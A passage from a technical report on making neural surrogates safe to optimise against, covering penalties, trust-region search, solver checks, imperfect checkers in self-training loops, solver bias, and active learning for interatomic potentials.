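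The drawback is that the search also rejects unfamiliar designs that really are better. An unfamiliar design with a true score of 15 would lose in the same way, even if the surrogate had predicted its score exactly. The uncertainty penalty also gives no protection where the surrogate's error is large but its stated uncertainty is small. A distance penalty does not depend on the stated uncertainty, but it treats all changes of the same size as equally risky. As the reactor surrogate showed, the risk can depend much more on which parameter changes than on how far it changes.

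Retraining loops often add the uncertainty term κσ(x) to the score instead of subtracting it, so that the search proposes designs the model can learn from. This makes sense for choosing which designs to check, but it would favour uncertain predictions when choosing which design to build. The same optimiser may therefore need different settings for the two tasks.

A conservative model builds the caution into the surrogate itself. Training minimises the usual squared error plus an extra term,

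Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + α × [average f(x̃) − average f(xᵢ)],

where the xᵢ are the training designs. The x̃ are designs that an optimiser finds during training by starting from the xᵢ and moving towards higher predicted scores. The extra term lowers the predictions for the designs that a search would favour and supports the predictions for the training designs. As false peaks appear in the model, the optimiser finds them and training flattens them.

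Training also flattens true peaks outside the data, because there is no way to tell them from false ones using the data alone. Engineers also have to choose the weight α. If it is too small, false peaks remain, and if it is too large, the search never moves far from the training designs. Finding a good value usually takes some solver runs. Since the model is trained to underestimate many designs, its predictions are not suitable as forecasts of performance.

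### Trust-region search

Penalties and conservative models make a search more cautious but add no new information. Trust-region search checks one design with the solver at every step and uses the result to set the maximum size of the next step.

Each step starts from a design that the solver has already checked. The optimiser finds the best predicted design within a certain radius of it, and the solver computes the true improvement. The search then compares the two gains:

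ratio = actual gain / predicted gain.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a gain of 10 points and the solver finds a gain of 2. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.2. A common rule is to shrink the radius if the ratio is below 0.25, enlarge it if the ratio is above 0.75, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Here the radius shrinks, for example by half. The new design is still 2 points better than the old one, so the search continues from there. If the solver had found a loss, the search would have gone back to the old design and tried a shorter step.

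Shorter steps help because shortening a step reduces the surrogate's error faster than its predicted gain. If the surrogate has the right value and slope at the starting design, the error grows with the square of the distance from it, while the predicted gain grows roughly in proportion to the distance. The table shows what steps of different lengths would have achieved under these assumptions.

| Length of step | Predicted gain | Error | Actual gain | Ratio |
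|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full radius | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Half | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Quarter | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

Half the step would have brought a larger actual gain than the full one.

A neural surrogate may have the wrong value and slope at the starting design. Adding the difference between the solver's answer and the prediction corrects the value. Correcting the slope requires the solver's derivatives, which some solvers can calculate with about as much computation as one more run. Without the slope correction, the error may shrink only in proportion to the step, and the ratio can stay poor however small the radius becomes. If both are corrected and the true function is smooth, standard results guarantee that the search approaches a design where the slope is zero, which is usually better than all nearby designs.

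Trust-region search needs at least one solver run per step, and the runs have to follow one another. If a CFD run takes five hours, 30 steps take more than six days. The search may also miss a better design far away, because each step only considers nearby designs. Where drag jumps, no radius makes the surrogate accurate on both sides of the jump, and the search may stall there. If engineers also retrain the surrogate after every step, trust-region search becomes a form of validated retraining that only proposes designs near those already checked.

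### What a final solver check catches

The simplest protection is to run the solver on every design that the search selects. In the example with 990 familiar and 10 unfamiliar designs, a shortlist of the 20 designs with the best surrogate scores would contain about four of the unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar designs are really 10 points worse than the rest, far fewer reach the shortlist, and an accurate solver corrects the scores of any that do. The company then chooses by the solver's scores, so the surrogate's overestimates no longer affect the company's forecast.

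Checking also exposes mistakes in how engineers use a surrogate. In an early version of their system, Jeong and colleagues left the inlet and outlet sections out of the channel layouts they gave the surrogate, although its training layouts had included them. The scores looked plausible but had almost no correlation with the physics (about 0.04), and the program reported no error. The mistake also made the worse of two editing methods look better.

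Solver checks are more useful during the search than after it. In the band-stop searches of Xue and colleagues, combining an uncertainty signal with solver checks during the search raised the success rate from 28% to about 50%. Guiding the search with an uncertainty signal alone, and simulating the most promising patterns only afterwards, gave 23% or 24%, so the solver results probably account for much of the improvement.

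A longer shortlist is less likely to leave out a good design. In the example of 1,000 designs with errors of 2 points, a design that is really 3 points better than the others would need a predicted advantage of about 4.1 points to rank in the top 20. It would get there only 29% of the time. Checking the top 100 raises its chance of being checked to 59%, but takes five times as many solver runs. Checking some designs at random would show whether the surrogate tends to underestimate certain kinds, but would be unlikely to find this one.

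A solver check also covers only the quantities that the solver computes. A drag simulation does not show whether a car is stable in a crosswind, protects its passengers in a crash or is affordable to make. Optimisation can worsen any property left out of its goals and limits. The battery study, for example, covers only one level of heat. A plate that CFD confirms at that level might cool a battery poorly during fast charging, and confirming more plates at the same level would not reveal this. The check also misses errors in the solver itself, which a search can exploit too.

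### What aviation bodies ask about the operating domain

Aviation authorities and standards bodies have started to set out how developers should state where a learned model may operate. The central term is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions developers designed a system for. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, state the basic requirement that conditions in use must match those in the training data.

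The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the operational design domain (ODD) as a new concept in its guidance on data-driven AI. An ODD gives the permitted range of each relevant parameter and describes how the parameters depend on each other. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Describing these dependencies makes it possible to exclude unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, which the ranges alone would allow.

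*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) says that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps, and that existing methods have difficulty doing this for systems with many parameters. Certifying a surrogate with a grid takes so many checks for the same reason. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) says that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the ODD and trace it through to the neural network.

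Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to the separate areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

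A joint committee of two aviation standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, is also writing a standard for aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. The committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The page for EUROCAE's half of the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

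The joint standard covers systems in operation, not the software engineers use to design them, but a design team could also state the domain first and then show that the data cover it. The team would need to be stricter about gaps. An aircraft system mostly meets common conditions, so a gap covering 1% of its domain may rarely matter, but an optimiser can repeatedly pick designs from such a gap, as in the example where 1% of the designs supplied the winner 99% of the time. The team would also have to build the domain's limits into the optimiser, because a written description does not stop a search from leaving the domain.

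## How accurate the checking must be

Retraining on checked cases passes the checker's errors on to the model along with its correct answers. Some loops of checking and retraining work even with a poor checker, while others go wrong because of a small error that is always in the same direction. Arithmetic is useful for studying this because researchers know the right answers and can vary the checking while keeping the rest of the loop fixed.

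### Additions of up to 100 digits

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on two million additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. They wrote all numbers backwards, with the units first, so each digit of the sum depended on only two digits and a carry. The network then answered 50,000 additions of 17-digit numbers, and they trained it further on these answers together with the original data. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. Eventually the network got every digit right in almost all additions of 100-digit numbers.

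The loop worked without any check on these answers because the network was usually right about numbers one digit longer than those in its training data. The rule for addition is also the same at every length, so the original examples already contained what the network needed. Examples of shorter cars may not contain what a network needs to make predictions about a longer car, because air may flow around the longer car in a way that it does not around shorter ones.

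The unchecked loop failed on harder tasks. Addition is harder when numbers are written the normal way, because the first digit of the sum can depend on a carry from the last digit. A network that started with 10-digit numbers in this format began to fail after a few rounds. The researchers also trained a network to multiply numbers of up to five digits, with the intermediate steps written out. After seven rounds without checking, it solved only 13.7% of problems with two six-digit numbers.

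### What filtering changed

Lee and colleagues then added two filters, neither of which uses the correct answers. Wrong answers are often too short because the network leaves out digits or steps, so the length filter discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy on addition in the normal format stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

The voting filter uses five separately trained networks and keeps an answer only if at least four of them agree. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, single networks were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both filters, the networks reached almost perfect accuracy on six-digit multiplication by round 7 and on nine-digit multiplication by round 31.

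Voting works here because a long multiplication has one right answer and a huge number of wrong ones. Suppose each network is right 31% of the time, independently of the others. At least four of the five are then right on

5 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69 + 0.31⁵ ≈ 3.5%

of problems, and four networks almost never agree on the same wrong answer. The vote would discard most of the data but keep very few errors. Real networks tend to succeed on the same problems, so more answers would pass. Discarding data is affordable because a computer can generate new multiplication problems for almost nothing.

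More data did not make up for the lack of a vote. A loop with five times as many unfiltered answers did even worse than one with the usual number. Voting also worked less well on unfamiliar sizes when all five networks learned from the same set of answers, presumably because their mistakes became more alike. Voting among networks cannot remove an error they all make, such as overestimating the energies of hydrogen compounds.

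The researchers used mazes to compare voting with a true checker. They trained networks to find routes of up to nine steps through mazes without loops, then lengthened the routes by one step per round. Without filtering, the retraining collapsed. With a unanimous vote of three networks, it reached routes of 30 steps. A checker that tested whether each step followed a passage and whether the route ended at the goal helped about as much as the vote. Checking only the steps worked much better than checking only the end, since a route can reach the goal by passing through walls.

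### Error avalanches

If too many wrong answers enter the training data, they make the network less accurate on the next, slightly harder problems, which adds still more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. A simple model shows when it happens. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a network trained on them gets a share ae + b of the next problems wrong. Here b is the error rate it would have with perfect labels, and a is how strongly training amplifies label errors. If a filter lets through a fraction q of the wrong answers, the next share of wrong labels is roughly

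q × (ae + b).

With a = 1.5 and b = 1%, the share of wrong labels grows from 1% in the first round to 75% in the ninth if there is no filter (q = 1). A filter that removes nine in ten wrong answers (q = 0.1) keeps the share at about 0.12%. The loop is stable as long as q × a is below 1, so the filter must remove a larger share of wrong answers when training amplifies errors more strongly.

Errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. The networks' own mistakes followed patterns, since wrong digits were usually off by one and missing digits were mostly near the end. Lee and colleagues put different kinds of wrong labels into the training data at round 5 or round 20 and ran the loop for five more rounds. Missing or slightly altered digits did more harm than random numbers of the right length. The network stayed accurate until the share of wrong labels passed a threshold, and then its accuracy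 crashed. The threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5.

In another test, the network still performed well when random numbers replaced 80% of its newest labels. Networks trained on their own mistakes did worse than networks trained on labels with a similar share of random errors.

The same difference matters for a surrogate that predicts a quantity. Suppose each label is

y + b(x) + ε,

where y is the true value, b(x) an error that depends on the design x in a regular way, and ε a random error that averages to zero. Training on squared error leads the network towards the average label, which is y + b(x). Averaged over 100 similar designs, a random error of 4% shrinks to about 0.4%, but a regular error of 4% remains 4%.

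The networks also repeated particular mistakes. Their accuracy on additions with wrong labels fell further as the rounds went on, even though they often still learned to add longer numbers. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model is right about a case the checker got wrong.

A network can also have high average accuracy but make more errors on rare, difficult cases. Lee and colleagues tested networks on additions in which a carry passes along 20 digits, which almost never happens with random numbers. Accuracy remained near perfect when numbers were written backwards but fell to 80% when they were written normally.

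### Reach that grew with the rounds

These experiments also provide evidence that retraining can make a model accurate beyond its training data. For copying strings and for backwards addition, Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the training data the network handled with over 99% accuracy. This number grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

As the network's reach grew, the researchers took larger steps, adding every length on which its accuracy exceeded 99%. A similar schedule for multiplication reached ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, choosing steps this way required the right answers to problems beyond the training data, which Lee and colleagues note are usually unavailable in practice. An engineer would have to run the solver beyond the boundary or rely on an uncertainty signal.

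The loop also needed a known scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits, and no single number orders car shapes from easy to hard. The network also had to be able to solve some problems slightly harder than those in its training data before the loop began. When multiplication problems did not include the intermediate steps, it solved too few of these harder problems for the loop to work.

### Model collapse

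Model collapse is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Each round of training copies the previous model's errors and adds new ones from random sampling, and no outside information corrects them.

Some studies report that language models improve by training on their own text, and others report that they collapse. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using two OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, a model trained on about 750 million words of its own text (a billion tokens). After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model did not raise the score.

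Training on the same amount of real text improved the smaller model and left the larger one's score about the same, so the training settings alone do not explain the decline. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-training depends on outside knowledge that people build into the process. The arithmetic experiments fit this explanation because the researchers chose the order of difficulty and knew that wrong answers tend to be short.

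A model may produce good answers but be unable to identify them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a transformer to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. Its standard answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated highest was that accurate for only 19.2%. A new network trained on ten million of the original network's unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a perfect checker selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

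### How many wrong answers a checker may accept

Feng and colleagues also derived a condition for imperfect checkers. Suppose a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and the checker keeps right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the training data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a checker, training works only if fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong. A checker that keeps every right label and a quarter of the wrong ones raises this limit to 80%. For a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that accuracy is 100% below the limit and zero above it. The proof assumes that the checker selects each example independently. A flexible network could still learn an error in one region of designs if the checker keeps most of the wrong labels there.

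A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. In an experiment on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, using Llama-3 to select summaries helped no more than selecting them at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Using Llama-2 itself to select them worked better.

The required accuracy also depends on how the loop uses the checker. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to the same question, and training compares them and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this process and finds that wrong answers disappear if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. A checker that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones meets this condition even if 70% of the answers are wrong. With that many wrong answers, copying every accepted answer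 would require a better checker, because the condition of Feng and colleagues allows at most 60% wrong answers with this one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random checker errors while training a language model to write short programs. The checker ran tests on each program, and the researchers inverted all its results for a randomly chosen share of the groups of programs. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct checking. With 30% inverted, the score was about two points lower than with correct checking. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true losses could be somewhat larger. Inverting a share p of the groups multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2p, so inverting 20% reduces the signal to 60% of its original strength without reversing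 its direction.

When a weak language model judged the programs instead, the best score was 70%, compared with 87% for a stronger judge and 90% for correct checking. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once. The random errors also changed each time a problem came up, so the experiment did not test a checker that is always wrong about the same kind of program.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined this lasting kind of error in test suites that pass some faulty programs. In three families of models, training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs. But almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mainly on tasks that an analysis could identify in advance. A checker can be good enough on average and still train the model to make errors on particular tasks.

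Under favourable conditions, retraining can succeed even if an outside source supplies only a few correct answers. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop that sends the questions a model fails to such a source. It proves that if a share β of the source's answers is correct, the model eventually answers almost every training question correctly, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/β. However, the proof assumes a reliable test of the model's own answers, so it does not cover inaccurate checking.

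In one experiment on school mathematics problems, a small language model started at 21.9% accuracy. After five rounds of training, its accuracy fell to 15.3% without checking and rose to 37.1% when it learned only from its own correct answers. When it also learned from imperfect outside answers to the questions it had failed, accuracy reached 44.6%. But on a programming task, the outside answers made little difference to accuracy on new problems.

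A checker that only accepts or rejects answers also cannot supply an answer that the model never proposes. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own correct solutions and tested it on similar problems. Over four rounds, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 41.9% to 57.6%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 76% to 83% in the first round, then hardly changed. The later rounds mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. A physics solver does not have this limit, since it calculates the answer itself.

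### Where a biased checker leads

A solver's answers may all be wrong in the same direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed how a biased checker affects repeated retraining in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their mathematical model, a linear regression generates data, and a checker accepts each data point that lies close enough to the prediction from the checker's estimate θ_c. They proved that the distance between the regression's parameters and θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, apart from random error that vanishes as the number of accepted points grows.

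The model therefore ends up with the checker's error. A stricter checker speeds this up but does not change the final error. Accuracy can improve at first, because checking removes random errors, and then get worse as the model takes on the checker's bias. Yi and colleagues found similar early gains, followed by a plateau, in a network that generates images of handwritten digits. With weaker checkers, the plateau came earlier or the images got worse.

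The same thing can happen with a solver. Suppose a car's real drag coefficient is 0.300, but the solver calculates 0.312, which is 4% too high. A surrogate first predicts 0.280, and each round of retraining halves the gap between its prediction and the solver's answer.

| Round | Prediction | Error compared with the solver | Error compared with the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.280 | −10.3% | −6.7% |
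| 1 | 0.296 | −5.1% | −1.3% |
| 2 | 0.304 | −2.6% | +1.3% |
| 3 | 0.308 | −1.3% | +2.7% |
| 4 | 0.310 | −0.6% | +3.3% |
| Limit | 0.312 | 0% | +4.0% |

Engineers who compare the surrogate only with the solver see steady improvement, even though its real accuracy gets worse after round 2. They need to know the real drag to decide when best to stop. Held-out simulations do not help, because they contain the solver's bias too.

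The surrogate's difference from the solver will also vary from car to car. If these differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the typical error compared with the real cars is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1% would lower the typical error only to 4.0%.

Solver error also shrinks the region that each check certifies. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 5% and an error of 1% at the checked case, the radius was 0.1. If the solver may be wrong by 2%, the error at the checked case can be 3%, and the radius falls to 0.05. Covering six parameters then takes a million checks instead of 15,625. If the solver may be wrong by 4%, the radius is zero, so no number of checks can certify the surrogate to within 5% of reality.

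### What a solver's answer inherits

A solver divides space into a mesh of small cells and calculates an approximate solution on it. For turbulent flow, it usually needs a simplified model of the eddies too small for the mesh. Its answer also depends on material properties and on the conditions the engineer specifies, such as air speed or the way a part is held in place. For example, if a simulation of a metal bracket assumes a stiffness 4% too high, every calculated deflection is about 4% too small, and a surrogate trained on these results learns the same error.

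Engineers distinguish two ways of testing a solver. Verification asks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether those equations describe the real object well enough for the intended use. Refining the mesh is part of verification. Suppose three meshes, each with cells half as wide as the one before, give drag coefficients of 0.320, 0.314 and 0.3125. For many methods, halving the cell width cuts the mesh error to about a quarter, so engineers can estimate the value for an infinitely fine mesh as

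0.314 + (0.314 − 0.320)/3 = 0.312.

This removes the mesh error but does not show that the real car's value is 0.300. The remaining 4% error comes from the equations and assumptions, and only a comparison with measurements can reveal it. A second solver can reveal some errors, but if both solvers use the same turbulence model, both may give the same wrong answer.

If the solver's bias is the same percentage for every design, it distorts forecasts such as a car's electric range but not the ranking of designs. A bias that varies between designs can also change the ranking. Suppose design A has a real drag coefficient of 0.300 and the solver calculates 0.312, while design B has a real coefficient of 0.306 and the solver calculates 0.303. A surrogate that matches the solver perfectly will rank B above A, although A has less drag.

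### From formal proof to physical test

Checkers differ in how certain their answers are and how directly those answers apply to a real product. The table is ordered from checkers that give the most certain answers about a formal statement to those that give the most direct evidence about a product.

| Checker | What a correct result establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A statement follows from its assumptions | The assumptions may not describe the real problem |
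| Rule test | An answer obeys the tested rules | The rules may leave out something important |
| Physics solver | The approximate solution of the chosen equations | The mesh, turbulence model, material data and conditions |
| Physical test | How an object behaved in the test | Measurements, and differences between the test and actual use |

A vote among models is weaker than any of these as evidence, because it adds no outside information.

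A good physical test is the best checker available for a real car, but it also has errors. A wind tunnel's walls affect the airflow, a scale model may lack small details, and repeated measurements differ slightly. Physical tests are also too slow and expensive to label thousands of designs.

Engineers can instead use a few tests to estimate the solver's bias. Suppose they test five cars and find that the solver's drag values are 4% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1% between cars. The estimated bias has a standard error of about 1%/√5, or 0.45%. Dividing the solver's values by 1.04 before retraining would remove most of the bias for similar cars but leave the variation of about 1% between them.

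This correction is itself a prediction from a small dataset, and it may fail when the search reaches a new kind of shape. If all five tested cars are notchbacks, the 4% may not apply to a fastback, because air leaves its rear differently. Some physical tests therefore need to use designs from the latest round of the search, including the one the company intends to build.

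## What retraining with a physics solver has achieved

Experiments with real solvers show that retraining can make a predictor accurate on a kind of case it used to get badly wrong. Most of these experiments test the retrained model only on cases very similar to the ones just checked, so they give little evidence about how accurate it would be on the next unfamiliar kind.

### An unfamiliar sedan

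In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization*, Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate that predicts a car's drag coefficient from points on its surface. They took one people carrier, one SUV and one sedan, and made 150 variants of each by reshaping a few regions, such as the edge of the bonnet and the rear spoiler. They ran a CFD simulation of each of the 450 variants and used 360 of the simulations for training.

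The surrogate is a mixture of experts. An encoder turns the surface points into a list of numbers, and several small networks, the experts, each predict the drag from that list. A gating network weights each expert according to the car, and the surrogate outputs the weighted average of their predictions. Different experts can therefore specialise in different kinds of car.

Two tests, or gates, determine when to run the solver. The first is applied to a new car before any search begins. It measures the distance from the car's representation to that of the nearest training car, the average distance to the five nearest, and the angle to the most similar one. The limits come from the same measurements among the training cars. If the new car exceeds at least two of the three limits, the system simulates variants of it, adds a new expert and retrains the network on the old and new data together.

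After an optimiser finds the design with the lowest predicted drag, the second gate calculates that design's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. If at least 40% of the training designs are further out, the gate accepts the design without running the solver. Otherwise the solver computes the drag, and the system accepts the design if the prediction was within 2.5% of the solver's result and the drag is lower than the original car's. If either condition fails, the system simulates more variants near that design, retrains the surrogate and repeats the search.

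Fan and colleagues tested the first gate with a second sedan of different proportions, which failed all three comparisons. They simulated 150 variants of this sedan, using 120 for training, 15 for validation and 15 for the final test.

| On the 15 test shapes | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| R² | −18.42 | 0.9525 |
| Mean percentage error | 14.88% | 1.84% |
| Pairs of designs ranked correctly | 60% | 92% |

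The optimiser then chose a design for which the surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.2599 and the solver computed 0.2541. The original car's coefficient was 0.2745, so the design reduced drag by 7.4%, more than the 5.3% the surrogate had predicted. The surrogate's error of 0.0058 is small compared with the total drag coefficient but equals 28% of the reduction.

The two R² scores are hard to reconcile with the average errors. After retraining, the average error was 0.0057 and R² was 0.9525, which implies that the true drag coefficients had a standard deviation of at least 0.026. Before retraining, the average error on the same shapes was only 0.041, but an R² of −18.42 would require an error above 0.3 on at least one of them, which is about as large as the drag coefficient itself. Either the original network made very large errors on one or two shapes, or one of the figures is wrong.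 The percentage errors and the rankings are therefore safer evidence of the improvement.

The new sedan received 120 training simulations, as many as each of the three original cars, so the experiment does not show that the earlier data reduced the number of simulations needed for the new car. Training a second network on the 120 new simulations alone would have tested this, but Fan and colleagues report no such comparison. In experiments by Nerrise and colleagues, a network trained from scratch on ten new simulations did as well as one with earlier training.

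Fan and colleagues also do not report the surrogate's accuracy on the original cars after retraining. Including the old simulations in the training data usually limits forgetting, but retraining also changed the gating network, which affects predictions for every car.

All 15 test shapes were variants of the same sedan as the 120 training shapes. The result therefore shows that the training domain now includes this sedan, but not that the surrogate became more accurate on other unfamiliar cars. Trying the surrogate on a third sedan before simulating any variants of that car would have tested this.

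For the SUV, the second gate led to retraining and a better design. The optimiser's first choice had a predicted drag coefficient of 0.3389, but the solver computed 0.3486, so the computed improvement over the original 0.3645 was only about 60% of the predicted one. After the predictor was retrained on variants near that design, a new search found a design with a computed drag coefficient of 0.3355, which raised the reduction from 4.4% to 8.0%. This result comes from a single search, and Fan and colleagues do not state how many extra simulations it took.

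The gate also shares the known weakness of the Mahalanobis distance. The three original cars form separate clusters in the representation, so the gate could classify a design in the empty space between them as familiar.

Several authors are affiliated with TenFong Technology or the carmaker IM Motors, both of which may have a commercial interest in such a system. All the drag values come from one solver, with no wind-tunnel tests. The simulation data are public, so other groups can repeat the training.

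### Learning during a simulation

Researchers have far more experience with retraining loops for interatomic potentials. A simulation moves atoms in many small steps, and at each step the potential calculates the forces on them. To retrain the potential during the simulation, the program also calculates how unfamiliar the current arrangement of atoms is. If this value exceeds a limit, the program pauses the simulation, calculates the correct energy and forces with DFT, and retrains the potential before continuing.

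Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, concluded that this method avoids all extrapolation and makes a simulation "completely reliable". In their test on lithium at its melting point, described in a review by Chepkasov and colleagues, a simulation ran for half a microsecond without failing, with about 50 additional DFT calculations. A simpler method that added an arrangement every 100 steps used 1,500 additional calculations, and its simulations still failed, after 150 picoseconds instead of 15.

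The method extends the training domain wherever the simulation leaves it, so its reliability is limited to the conditions of that simulation. A different temperature or a new defect may require more DFT calculations. The warning can also miss errors. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a study of a liquid electrolyte in which two kinds of potential wrongly predicted that lithium ions would pair up. Correcting this took several more rounds of training after the initial training had seemed sufficient.

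Potentials trained this way can be accurate for structures much larger than any in their training data. One group simulated a dislocation (a line defect in a crystal) in tungsten. Whenever the simulation reached an arrangement of atoms unlike those in the training data, their program cut out the roughly 100 atoms around it and ran DFT on only those. After training on 20 to 40 such pieces, the potential predicted that the dislocation starts to move at a stress of 2.29 gigapascals, within the range of 1.71 to 2.8 from earlier DFT estimates. A similar method gave a hardness for silicon of 11.7 to 12.5 gigapascals, within the range of 11.1 to 14 measured in laboratories. After retraining, the training data covered the surroundings of each atom in these structures, though not the structures as a whole.

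### A fault that the validation data hid

Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels*, found a serious fault in a pretrained potential that the usual tests had missed. They used the potential to simulate a solution containing more lithium salt than water by weight. The simulation ran stably, and its density was only 7% below the measured value. But one lithium ion was stuck 0.53 ångströms from a water molecule's oxygen atom, when the normal distance is about 2 ångströms.

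The potential had almost no training examples with lithium and oxygen closer than 1.5 ångströms. Real atoms repel strongly at such distances, but the potential predicted a strong attraction. Bi and colleagues think it extrapolated the attraction it had learned at larger distances.

Bi and colleagues first tried retraining on 10, 50 or 100 randomly chosen moments of this faulty simulation, three times for each number. The validation data came from the same simulation. With 50 or 100 moments, the error in the forces was about 0.04 eV per ångström, which developers would normally accept. Yet five of the nine retrained potentials still had the fault when used in new simulations. The validation data contained arrangements like those in the training data, not the ones that would arise when the retrained potentials were used to run a simulation.

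A measure of unfamiliarity did reveal the fault. For each atom, it calculates

u = hᵀ A⁻¹ h,

where h is the list of numbers in the network's last layer for that atom, and the matrix A summarises these lists for the training atoms. This is close to a squared Mahalanobis distance. Converted into an expected error in the forces, it was about 0.3 eV per ångström for a typical atom and up to about 10 for the trapped lithium.

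Bi and colleagues then ran eight rounds, each time simulating the salt solution with the current potential, labelling the ten most unfamiliar moments and retraining. The false attraction was weak after two rounds and gone after four. After eight rounds, the average density was 1.705 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with a measured 1.713.

The checker in this experiment was another neural potential rather than DFT, though that potential had reproduced measured properties of the same solution. The loop also differed from random selection in two ways, because it chose unfamiliar moments and ran a new simulation in every round, while the random choices all came from the original faulty simulation. New simulations alone might have removed much of the fault, since each one shows where the latest potential goes wrong.

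Chepkasov and colleagues cite an experiment on the energy needed to move a sulphur atom into a vacancy in molybdenum disulphide, and its results support this explanation. Retraining once on arrangements from a pretrained potential's simulation did not give the right energies, whether with 600 arrangements or 2,000. Three rounds of retraining, each using a new simulation, gave the right energies with 600 arrangements in total. So repeating the simulation and retraining can matter more than the number of arrangements.

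### Active against random selection

Many studies report that active selection, which chooses cases by uncertainty or diversity, needs fewer solver runs than random selection. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes a comparison in which active selection reached about the same error with less than half as many training structures. The size of the advantage depends strongly on the task.

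Bi and colleagues compared random choice with choice by uncertainty on water and ice. They started from a potential trained on liquid water and added ice structures from a pool. With 50 additions, the typical energy error was 11.9 millielectronvolts (meV, thousandths of an eV) per atom for random choice and 3.1 for choice by uncertainty. With 100 additions, choice by uncertainty reached 1.7, close to the 1.3 of a potential trained on 3,955 structures. On the worst 1% of test structures, random choice still had about seven times the error of that fully trained potential.

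The difference was more extreme when they retrained a pretrained potential. With 50 random additions, its error was about 6,550 meV per atom, compared with 5.4 when the additions were chosen by uncertainty. Before retraining, nearly all the error had come from one dense form of ice that exists only at high pressure. The random additions probably included too few examples of this form to remove most of that error. If 2% of the candidates belong to a rare kind, for example, 50 random picks miss it 36% of the time. Active selection therefore helps most when a few unusual candidates cause most of the error.

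The gains are smaller elsewhere. In *Tangent-Plane Evidential Uncertainty in Active Learning for Magnetic Interatomic Potentials* (2026), active selection reduced energy error by 36% for one magnetic material and 12% for another, although an improved training method may account for part of this. *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) compared random choice with three active strategies on carbon, silicon, iron and titanium oxides. Chepkasov and colleagues reported that choosing diverse materials did best most consistently. Its clearest gain was for the titanium oxides, where the error was 10.9% lower than with random choice.

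Active selection can also do worse than random selection. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) presents a method that selects structures as different as possible from those already chosen. With 800 structures of carbon, silicon or salt, models trained on its selections had energy errors 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than models trained on random selections, when tested on structures from the same source. But on a separate test set for carbon, they predicted forces and stresses less accurately than the randomly trained models. The method had selected many distorted structures, while the test set contained mostly structures near equilibrium. Chepkasov and colleagues report that replacing 20% of the selected structures with random ones near equilibrium gave a better balance.

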